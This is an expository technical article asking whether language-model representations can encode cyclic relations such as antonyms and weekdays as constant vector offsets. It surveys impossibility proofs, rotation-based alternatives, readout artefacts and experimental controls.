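# Whether linear representations in language models support cyclic relations such as antonyms and weekdays

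## What are vector offsets and cyclic relations?

Language models represent words as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Researchers call the difference between the vectors of two related words a vector offset. For some relations, different pairs of words have similar offsets. The offset from "France" to "Paris" resembles the offset from "Germany" to "Berlin", so adding it to the vector of another country should give a vector close to that of its capital.

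A cyclic relation leads back to the starting word after a fixed number of steps. The opposite of the opposite of "hot" is "hot", and seven steps of "next day" lead from Monday to Monday. Such relations are hard to represent with a vector offset. If adding a vector turns "hot" into "cold", adding it again should turn "cold" back into "hot", but adding a vector twice moves a point twice as far in the same direction. Whether a language model can still represent such a relation "linearly" depends on the definition of "linear", and researchers use at least three.

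### Word vectors and the king–queen analogy

A program can learn a vector for every word in a vocabulary by practising prediction on a large body of text, for instance by guessing a word from its neighbours. Nobody tells the program what a capital or a plural is. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, examined vectors of this kind and found that each relation had its own characteristic offset. Their example became the standard one:

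v(king) − v(man) + v(woman) ≈ v(queen)

Here v(woman) − v(man) is the offset from male to female. Adding it to the vector for "king" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", so the offset from "king" to "queen" is about the same as the offset from "man" to "woman".

The sum on the left of the ≈ sign almost never equals the vector of any word, so the method needs a readout, a rule that turns a vector back into a word. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) chose the word whose vector makes the smallest angle with the sum, excluding the words in the question. They wrote 19,544 analogy questions and accepted only the exact expected word, so synonyms counted as mistakes. One of their two new models, which learns by predicting the words around a given word, correctly answered 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those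 about grammar.

Those scores are impressive for plain addition, but they don't carry over to every list of relations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, another widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and below 30% on a larger one. The test is also weak because an offset may point from countries in general towards capitals in general without matching each country to its own capital. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) measured these two effects separately in *Analogies minus analogy test*. They judged the standard test flawed but still found real regularities in several popular sets of word vectors.

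### Activations and the residual stream

The word vectors of 2013 are fixed, so "light" has the same vector in every sentence. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, compute a new vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, and that vector depends on the surrounding text. Each of these vectors is called an activation.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer turns text into a prediction. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, then updates it through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads carry information from one token's vector to another's. The MLP then works on each token's vector separately and applies a non-linear function. Both add their output to the existing vector. This running sum is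 called the residual stream, and after the last layer the model converts it into probabilities for the next token.

In symbols, with h(ℓ) for a token's activation after layer ℓ, m(ℓ) for the output of the MLP and a(ℓ,1) to a(ℓ,J) for the outputs of the J attention heads:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + a(ℓ,1) + … + a(ℓ,J)

Researchers ran many of the relevant experiments on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. It has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each, and its activations are vectors of 4,096 numbers.

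Because a model's layers work by adding vectors, an experimenter can add another one and observe how the output changes. The addition is linear, but every later attention head and MLP receives the altered sum and may respond to it non-linearly. So adding a vector in the middle of a model is a different experiment from adding it to a word vector and looking up the nearest word, even when both additions are written with the same formula.

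### Relations that come back to the start

*Word2vec Conjecture and A Limitative Result* (Dai, 2020) uses the definition of order from group theory. The order of a relation is the smallest positive number of times it must be applied to bring every word back to itself. "Opposite of" has order 2. "The day after" has order 7, since this report counts Saturday and Sunday as weekdays. "The month after" has order 12, and Dai also includes the hours of the day, with order 24.

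Combining steps gives further relations. If s is the step to the next day, applying s twice gives "two days after", and k steps lead to the same day as l steps exactly when k and l differ by a multiple of seven. Relations on the same list of words can have different orders. Among the months, "three months later" has order 4 and "six months later" has order 2. Among the weekdays, any step that isn't a whole number of weeks has order 7, because 7 is prime.

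Most relations in the analogy tests are not cyclic. The relation "capital of" takes "France" to "Paris" but can't be applied again, because Paris is not a country and has no capital. Going back requires the inverse relation, which subtracts the offset instead of adding it. Similarly, the offset from male to female takes "king" to "queen", and its negative takes "queen" to "king". If the relation were instead "the counterpart of the other sex", it would have order 2, and the same offset would have to take "king" to "queen" and "queen" to "king".

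A similar point applies to the "Opposite" category in the test set of Mikolov and colleagues. The printed examples pair "possibly" with "impossibly" and "ethical" with "unethical", each going from a word to the same word with a negative prefix. An offset that only adds the negation could score well on questions like these, because they don't require removing it.

Antonyms are also less regular than weekdays. "Old" is the opposite of both "new" and "young", so taking the opposite twice can lead from "young" to "old" to "new". "Light" can be the opposite of "dark" or "heavy", and "purple" has no opposite. Calling antonymy a relation of order 2 is therefore partly an idealisation, and a clean experiment needs a list of mutual pairs in which each word counts as the right answer for the other. Each weekday and each month has exactly one successor, but there are only seven weekdays and twelve months,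 which leaves little data for fitting.

### Three meanings of "linear"

The claim that neural networks represent things linearly goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that it is really a family of claims about different mathematical objects, and that evidence for one member need not support another. For relations between words, three versions matter:

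1. A concept is one direction. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more of the concept it contains. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a formal version, in which an activation is the sum of one vector for each concept present: h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.
2. A relation is one constant offset. The partner of x is x + b, with the same b for every pair.
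3. A relation is one matrix. The partner of x is Wx, with the same W for every pair. Multiplying by a matrix can stretch, rotate or reflect a vector, and mathematicians call any such operation a linear map.

The formula R(x) = Wx + b covers both claims about relations. Setting W to the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged, gives the constant offset x + b. Setting b to zero gives the pure linear map Wx, which Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, credit to Paccanaro and Hinton (2001). With both W and b, the map is affine, though many papers call it linear. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) is one of the few to treat the added b as a real departure from Hinton's original idea.

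Whether a model uses an offset or a matrix matters when a relation is cyclic. Suppose that a model stored temperature as a single number, with "hot" at 1 and "cold" at −1. Temperature would then be a single direction. Multiplying by −1 turns either word into the other, so a matrix (here just one number) can represent the antonym relation. Adding −2 takes "hot" to "cold", but adding it again gives −3, where there is no word. Dai proves in general that no non-zero offset can represent a relation of finite order greater than 1, whereas a suitable matrix can.

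Weekdays also don't fit the idea that each concept has one direction. On a line from Monday to Sunday, those two days would be furthest apart, although they are neighbours in the week. Lee and colleagues list days and months among the known exceptions because experimenters have found them arranged in a circle, which needs two dimensions. A rotation of that circle is still a linear map. So weekdays might fail the first claim, must fail the second, and could satisfy the third.

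Offsets and matrices also differ in how well they fit ordinary relations. *Probabilistic Relation Induction in Vector Space Embeddings* (2017) reports that a constant offset fits superlatives ("big" to "biggest") well. No constant offset fits the relation between a whole and its parts, but a linear model describes it quite well. Hernandez and colleagues compared the two approaches inside language models, using 47 relations. For each relation, they estimated W and b from eight examples by measuring how small changes in the activation of the subject ("Miles Davis") altered the activation that yields the answer ("trumpet"). For 48% of the relations, the resulting map gave the model's own answer for most subjects. An offset alone did worse. For some relations, such as a company and its chief executive, the map often failed even though the model itself gave the right answers.

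These numbers depend on how the map is fitted and what it is fitted to predict. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) used more examples per relation, fitted maps to predict the vectors from which the model reads out its answer, and found linear structure where Hernandez and colleagues had reported none. Even when a matrix gives the right answers for a list of pairs, it may not be specific to that relation. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. The maps for "country of this capital" and "country of this food" were largely interchangeable, as if each picked out whatever country the activation contained.

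It also does not establish that the model computes with the matrix. Lee and colleagues argue that being able to read a feature off an activation with a linear formula does not show that the model's later computation uses the feature in that form. Evidence of use has to come from interventions, in which one changes the activation and checks that the output changes to match. They also want every claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and set of data. Their example is a network that learned the board game Othello. Linear formulas applied to its activations reached only 62–75% accuracy at telling black discs from white ones, but 99% at telling the current player's discs from the opponent's. The activations therefore did encode the discs linearly, but by player rather than by color.

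### What a cycle can test

This matters because researchers' methods rely on representations being linear. They read concepts out of activations by fitting directions, and they change models' behaviour, or "steer" them, by adding vectors to the residual stream. Lee and colleagues cite a well-known case in which strengthening a single direction made Claude 3 Sonnet's answers drift towards the Golden Gate Bridge. By December 2025 they had counted 612 papers that use the term "linear representation hypothesis", 447 of them from that year, and a large share of the papers they classify assume the hypothesis to justify a method.

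The assumption can change partway through an analysis. Yao and colleagues point to work by Arditi and colleagues on how models refuse requests. In one experiment, Arditi's group added a vector to the activations, so the vector's length mattered. In another, they removed the activations' component along the same line, which depends only on the vector's direction. Both interventions worked, but they are evidence for different versions of the assumption, and describing both results as "a refusal direction" obscures the difference.

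A relation such as country to capital barely tests the difference between a constant offset and a matrix, because it is applied only once. A cyclic relation must return to the starting word after a fixed number of applications (two for antonyms, seven for weekdays, twelve for months). A matrix can do this, whereas repeatedly adding the same offset seems unable to. In an apparent contradiction, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, got GPT-J to produce opposites by adding a single fixed vector to its residual stream.

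## Can adding one fixed vector ever go round a cycle?

Adding one fixed vector cannot go round a cycle if the sum has to equal the partner word's vector exactly. Todd and colleagues give a two-line proof of this in the same paper that reported producing opposites in GPT-J by adding a single vector. They used the proof to argue that their function vector could not be an ordinary vector offset.

Let w be the vector for "big", w′ the vector for "small" and v the supposed antonym offset. Each word is the opposite of the other, so v has to work in both directions:

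w + v = w′

w′ + v = w

Putting the first line into the second gives w + 2v = w, so v = 0. But then w = w′, so "big" and "small" have the same vector.

Adding a fixed vector v fails for longer cycles in the same way. For the weekdays, seven additions of v must lead back to the starting vector w, so w + 7v = w. In a cycle of n words, nv must be 0, so v = 0 and all n words share one vector.

The argument also applies when a relation doesn't always lead back to the starting word, as with antonyms. If every word on a finite list has one answer, and that answer is also on the list, then applying the relation repeatedly must eventually bring some word up again. If k steps separate its two appearances, then kv = 0, so the offset v is zero. For example, "young" may lead to "old", "old" to "new", and "new" back to "old", which gives 2v = 0. A non-zero offset can only work where the chain stops, as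 it does with countries and capitals.

Researchers on knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as "Ann is the spouse of Ben", ran into this problem before Todd and colleagues. TransE, a method from 2013, gives every entity and every relation a vector, and trains them so that the first entity's vector plus the relation's vector equals the second entity's vector. *Knowledge Graph Embedding Bi-Vector Models for Symmetric Relation* (2019) contains the same proof with "spouse" in place of "opposite". Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019) explain in *RotatE* that training drives the vector of a symmetric relation to zero, which pushes the entities it connects close together.

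### Dai's theorem

Dai asked more broadly whether every relation between words could have its own vector. He treated relations as things that can be combined. The seven relations from s ("the day after") to s⁷ ("the same day") form the group Z₇. Combining two of them means adding their numbers of days and taking the remainder after dividing by seven, so "five days after" followed by "four days after" is "two days after".

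If each relation is an offset, then combining two relations means adding their vectors. Going from word a to word b and on to word c gives (b − a) + (c − b) = c − a. A map that preserves combination like this is called a homomorphism. It must give "the same day" the zero vector, and give a relation and its inverse opposite vectors. If n repetitions of a relation lead back to the start, n copies of its vector must add up to zero.

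Repeatedly adding a real vector returns to the starting point only if the vector is zero. So s and all its powers get the zero vector, which gives "tomorrow" and "three days ago" the same representation. Dai counts a set of relations as well represented only if different relations get different vectors. He proves that offsets can't represent a set of relations well if it includes a relation of finite order greater than 1.

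The theorem depends on the kind of number in the vectors, but not on the number of dimensions, the training text or the learning algorithm. Adding 1s together never gives 0 in the real or complex numbers, but seven 1s add up to 0 in arithmetic modulo 7, so the proof fails there. Dai concludes that, although a learning program normally gets closer to some correct solution with more data or computing power, a cyclic relation has no correct constant offset to approximate.

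*Group Representation Theory for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Cai, 2019) had already described knowledge graphs in terms of groups. A symmetric relation such as marriage corresponds to a group element of order 2, which returns to the start after being applied twice but not once. TransE represents each relation as a translation, which adds a fixed vector. No translation has order 2, because adding the zero vector changes nothing, which gives it order 1, and repeatedly adding any other vector never leads back to the start.

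Dai also gives a version of the argument in terms of text. Word vectors of the 2013 kind roughly encode how likely each context word c is to appear near a given word w. On that reading, the offset from w to w′ is a list of logarithms of ratios, with one entry for each context word:

log [ P(c | w′) / P(c | w) ]

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) notes that several earlier explanations of word analogies start from such ratios. The idea is that "dress" appears more often near "queen" than near "king", and more often near "woman" than near "man", by about the same factor.

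If "office" were twice as common near each day of the week as near the day before, it would be 64 times as common near Sunday as near Monday. One more step would make it 128 times as common near Monday as near Monday, which is impossible. A constant factor would have to be 1 for every context word, so all seven days would appear in identical contexts. The regularity that explains the king–queen analogy therefore can't hold around a cycle.

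### Directions and lines

Dai argues that it doesn't help to treat a relation as only a direction or a line, because directions and lines are just vector spaces in which one ignores length, or length and sign. He raises the first possibility himself as an objection, since the standard analogy test compares angles and a relation's length may not matter. He finds the second, weaker version in *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015), where a relation is a line with no distinction between forwards and backwards.

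The homomorphism argument doesn't carry over to directions or lines, because addition isn't well defined without lengths. For example, the direction of "east plus north" depends on how far one goes each way. Directions and lines therefore need arguments of their own.

Dai's conclusion is right for directions. If every step moves some positive distance in the same direction, the position along that direction always increases, so the path can't return to its start. This is also true of steps that aren't parallel, as long as each one has a positive component along some shared direction.

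Rescaling each sum to any positive length before adding v again doesn't make a cycle possible either. Adding v turns a vector towards v, unless the vector already points along v or directly away from it. Each further addition turns it closer to v, but a cycle would have to turn it back at some point.

Dai's claim fails for antonyms if a line, rather than a vector, represents the relation. With "hot" at 1 and "cold" at −1, as before, the step from "hot" to "cold" is −2 and the step back is +2, and both lie on the same line. Other antonym pairs can have differences parallel to it. The relation "same word" involves no difference, so the line distinguishes antonyms from identical words, as Dai's standard requires.

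For weekdays he is right by that standard. If every next-day step lies on one line, so does every step of two or more days, which means "tomorrow" and "yesterday" share the same line. Even for antonyms, a line is not enough to find the answer, because you also need to know which way to move from a given word.

### Nearly constant offsets

Trained vectors never satisfy such equations exactly. Arora and colleagues derived an approximate version for ordinary relations, in which the difference between the words of a pair is a common vector plus a small amount of noise. To see whether a cyclic relation could work like that, let e(i) be the error at step i:

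w(i+1) = w(i) + v + e(i)

Add up the n equations for one full cycle. Since w(n) is the same as w(0), all the word vectors cancel:

e(0) + e(1) + … + e(n−1) = −nv

The lengths of the errors must therefore add up to at least n times the length of the common offset v, so on average an error is at least as long as v.

All of the error can fall on one step of the cycle. If the seven days are evenly spaced along a straight line from Monday to Sunday, and v is the offset from each day to the next, six of the steps have no error. The step from Sunday back to Monday has an error of −7v, so the average length of the seven errors is the length of v.

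The usual way to estimate a common offset v is least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. The best v is then the average of the steps. The steps around a full cycle add up to zero, so the best v is zero, which for "the day after" leaves each day's vector unchanged. Any other v increases the total squared error by n|v|², where |v| is the length of v.

The offsets between consecutive days average to zero over all seven steps for any seven vectors, including random ones, so an experimenter who finds this learns nothing about how the model arranges the days. If the experimenter holds out one step for testing, the other six add up to its negative. Their average is therefore −1/6 of the held-out step and points in the opposite direction. For months, the figure is −1/11.

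### Pairs listed in one order

A non-zero offset can still fit a list of antonyms if the list gives each pair in one order only, such as negative word first ("sad" to "happy", "bad" to "good", "ugly" to "beautiful"). If the vectors encode pleasantness along some direction, adding one offset can take every negative word to its positive partner. The proof doesn't apply because no word in the list is both a starting word and a target.

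*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) defines a linear analogy as a single displacement vector v that, when added to the first word of any ordered pair in a set, gives the second. The definition also requires that subtracting v from the second word gives the first. A true antonym relation is its own reverse, so v would have to equal −v.

An offset fitted to the one-way list therefore represents something like "make it positive". Adding it to "happy" gives a vector further from "sad". Reaching "sad" requires subtracting the offset, so one must first know whether a word is the negative or the positive member of its pair. A rule that chooses the sign for each word does more than add one fixed vector.

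The order of the words in each pair can also affect the size of the measured offset. If every pair differs by the same vector d, apart from its sign, and a share p of the pairs has the negative word first, the average offset is (2p − 1)d. It equals d if every pair has the negative word first, 0.8d if nine in ten do, and zero if half do. A good score on a list of antonyms therefore means little until someone has repeated the test with the pairs reversed.

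Word co-occurrence statistics don't reveal the problem. Ethayarajh and colleagues state a theorem about when an offset exists. Its conditions require a score, based on how often two words occur together, to be the same for every pair. Reversing a pair doesn't change its score, so a list with both "hot" to "cold" and "cold" to "hot" meets all the stated conditions, although no offset fits it.

### What the proof assumes

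The impossibility proof depends on five assumptions. Dropping one of them can make a cycle possible, but the cycle then usually comes from something other than the fixed vector.

1. One offset serves all pairs. The 2019 paper on "spouse" drops this and turns to models with two vectors, because one vector can't point in two opposite directions. For weekdays on a straight line, two offsets would be enough: v for six of the steps and −6v for the wrap-around step. Something still has to choose between them. Rotations also escape the proof at this point, since they move different words by different vectors.

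2. Each word has one vector. Imagine an endless line on which every seventh point counts as "Monday". Adding v could then go on forever and still name the right day. Ebisu and Ichise (2017), in *TorusE*, use TransE's addition rule in a space of this kind, where only the fractional part of each coordinate counts. Seven additions of 1/7 give 1, which is the same point as 0. Their aim was to stop the vectors from growing without limit, but the change also allows cycles. A language model does have many activations for "Monday", one for each context, so this assumption is doubtful there. Even so, the readout would have to recognise widely separated points as the same day.

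3. Questions and answers share a space. If answers have their own set of vectors, one can simply place each answer at the point where the addition lands. But the result can't go back in as the next question until something translates it, and the translation then closes the cycle. The 2013 methods do learn two vectors for each word, one for its role as a word and one for its role as context. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that, under idealised conditions, the second is a rescaled copy of the first. That wouldn't be enough, because every step would then multiply the distances between words by the same factor, and only a factor of 1 restores them after a full cycle.

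4. No non-linear step follows the addition. Word vectors meet this condition, whereas a transformer's later layers process the sum further, which is how a function vector can produce antonyms without being an antonym offset.

5. The sum equals the answer exactly. TransH, a successor to TransE, requires equality only after removing one direction from every vector. The vector for "spouse" is still zero, but the two spouses can differ in the direction that was removed. If one accepts approximate answers instead, the errors are on average at least as long as the offset. Whether they produce wrong words depends on the readout, since a sum can land far from the right word and still be closer to it than to any other.

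## How is a return to the starting point tested?

"Apply the relation seven times" can describe three different experiments, and a relation may pass one and fail another:

1. Add k copies of a vector v to one word vector or activation x, and read out a word at the end. The point reached is x + kv.
2. Apply the relation once, read out a word, and start again from that word's own vector.
3. Fit a matrix W and multiply by it k times, with no readout in between. The point reached is Wᵏx.

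In the first experiment, nothing happens between the additions, so adding v seven times is the same as adding one vector seven times as long. In a transformer, both change the same activation at the same layer. Todd and colleagues extend their proof to weekdays with the equation w + 7v = w, which describes this experiment. In their own tests, however, they added a function vector only once to each prompt. Given "Sunday", GPT-J answered "Monday" with the "next item" vector and repeated "Sunday" without it. This step wraps around the week correctly, but it doesn't show that seven steps would return to Sunday.

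The second experiment reads out a word after every step and starts the next step from that word's exact vector, which discards any error from the previous step. A lookup table of the seven days and their successors would also pass this test. Passing it therefore shows that the single steps are right but gives little evidence about how the vectors are arranged.

Repeated multiplication is the strictest of the three experiments because errors carry over from one step to the next, but it only makes sense if the matrix's output can serve as its next input. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) reports attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "one" into "two" by multiplying by a fixed matrix, in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Such a head receives the vector for "Monday" after the first MLP, but it outputs a different kind of vector, which raises the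 score of "Tuesday" as the next token. Taking a second step therefore requires reading out "Tuesday" and looking up its input vector, which is the same as the second experiment.

Some steering experiments use a different offset for each pair of days. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) move an activation from one day to another by adding the difference between the two days' average activations. These differences always add up to zero over a full week, so returning to the starting point is not evidence for a constant offset.

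For the two experiments without intermediate readouts, closure means that the vector comes back. A natural measure of failure is the distance between start and end, divided by d, the average distance between consecutive words:

closure error = |x(n) − x(0)| / d

A closure error of 0 means an exact return, and 1 means that the end point is one step away from the start. If v is as long as an average step, adding it n times always gives a closure error of n, which restates the impossibility proof. When words are fed back, each starting word either passes or fails. It passes if the walk first returns to it after exactly n steps.

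A map can return to its starting point without representing "the day after". A map that leaves every vector unchanged has a closure error of zero, and a map for "two days after" also returns after seven steps. A test therefore has to report the score for single steps along with the closure error.

### Seven days on a circle

Put the seven days evenly on a circle of radius 1, 360/7 ≈ 51.43 degrees apart:

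- Monday (1, 0)
- Tuesday (0.6235, 0.7818)
- Wednesday (−0.2225, 0.9749)
- Thursday (−0.9010, 0.4339)
- Friday (−0.9010, −0.4339)
- Saturday (−0.2225, −0.9749)
- Sunday (0.6235, −0.7818)

The offset from Monday to Tuesday is v = (−0.3765, 0.7818), with length 0.868. The answer is the day whose vector makes the smallest angle with the sum. All seven day vectors have the same length, so this is also the nearest day by distance.

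Monday + v is exactly Tuesday. Monday + 2v is (0.25, 1.56), at 81 degrees, which is 22 degrees from Wednesday and 30 from Tuesday. Monday + 3v is at 93 degrees, still closest to Wednesday, which is at 103. With further additions, the angle approaches that of v, 115.7 degrees, but never reaches it. Thursday is the closest day only beyond 128.6 degrees, so the answer remains Wednesday however many more times v is added. After seven additions the point is (−1.64, 5.47), which is 6.07 from Monday. Dividing this distance by the length of v, 0.868, gives a closure error of 7.

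Using the nearest day as the next starting point still doesn't complete the cycle. Wednesday + v is (−0.60, 1.76), at 109 degrees, and the nearest day is Wednesday again. If the current day is excluded, the nearest is Thursday. Thursday + v is (−1.28, 1.22), at 136 degrees, and the nearest day other than Thursday is Wednesday, so the sequence alternates between the two.

A rotation by 360/7 degrees turns each day into the next, and seven of them make 360 degrees.

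| Step | Adding v repeatedly | Snapping to the nearest day | Snapping, current day forbidden | Rotating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tuesday (51°) | Tuesday | Tuesday | Tuesday |
| 2 | Wednesday (81°) | Wednesday | Wednesday | Wednesday |
| 3 | Wednesday (93°) | Wednesday | Thursday | Thursday |
| 4 | Wednesday (99°) | Wednesday | Wednesday | Friday |
| 5 | Wednesday (103°) | Wednesday | Thursday | Saturday |
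| 6 | Wednesday (105°) | Wednesday | Wednesday | Sunday |
| 7 | Wednesday (107°) | Wednesday | Thursday | Monday |

Single steps look better than this. The same v takes Sunday to (0.25, 0), whose nearest day is Monday, so the wrap-around step is correct. It also gives the correct next day for Monday and Tuesday, but it leaves Wednesday and Thursday where they are and moves Friday back to Thursday and Saturday back to Friday. A test of only Sunday, Monday and Tuesday would therefore give a perfect score, even though it includes the wrap-around step.

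Weekdays are unevenly spaced in Llama-3.1-8B, where Gupta and colleagues measured gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Adding the vector v repeatedly still settles on one day, because each addition turns the sum towards v.

The rotation also shows why the choice of readout matters. If each turn also shrank the vector by 10%, a readout by angle would still identify all seven days correctly, but the vector would end at 48% of its original length, with a closure error of 0.60.

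### Why the walk gets stuck

The earlier proof assumed exact equality, which leaves open whether a poor offset and a forgiving readout could get round the week together. They can't, if the word vectors all have the same length and the readout takes the closest one. The closest word is then the one with the largest dot product with the sum. Write x(i) for the word at step i. In a cycle of three or more words, each next word has to score higher than the word just left:

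(x(i) + v) · x(i+1) > (x(i) + v) · x(i−1)

If we add these conditions over the full cycle, each side includes the dot product of every neighbouring pair once and the dot product of every word with v once. The two totals are equal, so no v can satisfy all the inequalities.

For antonyms, the next word and the word just left are the same, so the argument needs a small change. Suppose that the readout may also return the current word. Then "cold" must beat "hot" after the first addition, and "hot" must beat "cold" after the second. Adding the two conditions gives

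2 (hot · cold) > |hot|² + |cold|²

which no two vectors satisfy. The return becomes possible only when the rules forbid the current word. Under that rule, and leaving ties aside, every walk on a finite list ends up alternating between two words, because it has to repeat itself at some point and no longer cycle exists. Even the zero vector produces such an alternation between two words that are each other's nearest neighbour. An antonym test looks for exactly this pattern, and the exclusion rule can supply it without any offset at all.

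The usual rule can also make a correct return impossible, because standard analogy code excludes all three words in the question from the possible answers. In "hot is to cold as cold is to …", the right answer is "hot", which the code can't output. It also can't output "Monday" when the offset is taken from Monday to Tuesday. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, point out the same problem in ordinary questions such as "snow is to white as sugar is to …", where the correct answer, "white", is excluded.

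The rule against returning an input word exists because scores fall sharply without it. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) let the standard method return any word, and its accuracy on the test set of Mikolov and colleagues fell from 74% to 21%. I don't think either setting is neutral for a cyclic relation, so a report of such a test should give scores with and without the rule.

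### What a readout by angle rewards

Forbidding the question words matters so much because a readout by angle favours neighbours of the starting word. Write the first pair as a and a*, the second as b and b*, and their offsets as o(a) and o(b). Fournier and colleagues split the score of the right answer into three parts:

(b + o(a)) · b* = b · b* + o(a) · o(b) + o(a) · b

Only the middle term compares the two offsets. The first measures how similar b and b* are, and it was on average the largest of the three across forty relations. A similar pair can therefore score well even if its offset points in the wrong direction.

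For vectors of length 1, the same algebra implies that the answer moves on from b only if o(a) · o(b) exceeds 1 − b · b*. On the circle of days, this threshold is 0.38. When b is Tuesday, o(a) · o(b) is 0.47, so the answer moves on to Wednesday. When b is Wednesday, it is −0.17, so the walk stops there.

Rogers and colleagues suspected that offsets are too short to get from a word to its partner. Fournier and colleagues disagree, since they found offsets about as long as the word vectors. They attribute the failure to the offsets' directions, which are not similar enough. The circle supports them to a limited extent, since the walk gets stuck there even though v is 87% as long as a word vector.

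### Linzen's baselines

In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) compared the offset method with simpler rules to find out how much of an analogy score comes from neighbours. He used the 14 categories of the Mikolov test and three sets of word vectors, trained with different numbers of surrounding words. When no words were excluded as answers, the nearest word to the sum was b in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%. When the question words were excluded, the method averaged 60% accuracy on the middle set of vectors.

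One baseline ignores the first pair and returns the nearest neighbour of b. It scored 36 percentage points lower than the full method on average, but reached 70% on plurals. Another baseline subtracts the offset instead of adding it, and still got 45% of the plurals right. A third adds a* to b without subtracting a, and scored 29 percentage points lower than the full method.

Linzen also reversed the questions, which should make no difference if the offsets are consistent. Accuracy fell by 11 points on average. For American cities and their states it fell from 69% to 17%, perhaps because a state has many cities. But it also fell from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals, where each country has only one. The changes correlated with those of the nearest-neighbour baseline (0.72), so much of the asymmetry came from the words' neighbourhoods.

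Subtracting the offset v instead of adding it is an especially useful test for antonyms. If adding v and subtracting v both turn "hot" into "cold", the offset contributed nothing to the answer. For weekdays, subtracting v should give the previous day.

### Controls

An antonym test should apply the same offset v to both words of every pair, and count a pair as solved only if both answers are right. An offset that only makes words more positive then solves no pairs, even though it can give the right antonym for half of the words.

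Wrap-around steps should be scored separately, because a rule that handles every step except the one from the last item back to the first still gets 6 of 7 weekdays (86%) and 11 of 12 months (92%) right. The model itself may also be weak at wrap-around steps. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?", with steps of up to one full cycle. It answered 82% correctly for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours, and most of the errors came from questions that wrap around.

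Those figures also show why one should first check whether the model answers correctly when asked directly. A fitted map that fails on "two months after December" may be reproducing the model's own mistake. Todd and colleagues dealt with this by testing only words that the model got right after ten examples in the prompt. The test should also include a comparison without any intervention, since a model may already give the next day unaided.

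A fitted matrix needs to be tested on steps that were not used to fit it. Seven weekday vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are normally linearly independent, so some matrix maps each of them to any chosen successor. That matrix returns exactly to the starting day after seven steps, and one fitted to the days in a scrambled order would too.

Holding out one step is not always enough. Experimenters often subtract the average of the seven vectors first, so that x(1) + … + x(7) = 0. If W fits the first six steps exactly, the seventh follows from them:

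Wx(7) = −(Wx(1) + … + Wx(6)) = −(x(2) + … + x(7)) = x(1)

If only one step is held out, the prediction for it is perfect for almost any seven vectors, including random ones. Holding out two steps avoids this problem because the other five determine only the sum of the two missing answers.

Scrambling the order of the days also catches this problem. There are 720 ways to arrange seven days in a single cycle, few enough to test them all, and the calendar order should do better than the rest. Gupta and colleagues ran a related check, which required the shortest closed route through the seven average activations to follow the calendar. There are 360 such routes, ignoring direction, so the shortest would rarely match the calendar by chance.

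For ordinary pairs, the equivalent is to keep the first words and shuffle their partners, as Fournier and colleagues did for relations such as country and capital. Shuffling lowered the average similarity between offsets only from 0.198 to 0.170, so most of that similarity did not depend on which words were paired.

Finally, v has to work better than other vectors of the same length. Gupta and colleagues used random vectors at right angles to the circle of days as the comparison. For word vectors, a real but irrelevant offset is a harder test. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020), the offset from "man" to "woman" turned 76% of singular nouns into their plurals.

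### What each arrangement predicts

The table compares four idealised arrangements. With parallel offsets, every pair differs by the same vector, and the relation runs one way, as from country to capital. With one polarity axis, the two antonyms in each pair lie at opposite ends of a shared direction, and the relation runs both ways. In the ring, the seven days lie on a circle. Unrelated pairs consist of random vectors. The rows on feeding words back assume vectors of equal length and no ties.

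| Test | Parallel offsets | One polarity axis | Ring | Unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle between two offsets | 0° | 0° or 180°, depending on the order within each pair | 51° for consecutive steps | About 90°, or 120° for consecutive steps of a cycle |
| Add v to a held-out word | Right | Right from one end only | Right only near the step that supplied v | Chance |
| Subtract v | Leads from second word to first | Right from the other end only | Previous day, near the same step | Chance |
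| Add n copies of v | No return | No return | No return | No return |
| Feed each word back | Stops at one word | Stops at one word | Stops at one day | Stops at one word |
| Feed back, current word forbidden | Ends alternating between two words | Can alternate between antonyms, a false success | Ends alternating between two days | Ends alternating between two words |
| Apply a fitted matrix n times to held-out words | No return | Returns after 2 | Returns after 7 | Chance |
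| Shuffle the partners or the order | Score falls | Score falls | Score falls | No change |

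## What do measured offsets do for antonyms and weekdays?

Offsets measured in real word vectors do poorly on antonyms. The cyclic structure of antonymy can't be the whole reason, because offsets do even worse on several one-way relations. Weekdays and months have been studied much less. Researchers have measured how the days are arranged, but no published test appears to apply a measured next-day offset repeatedly through the whole week.

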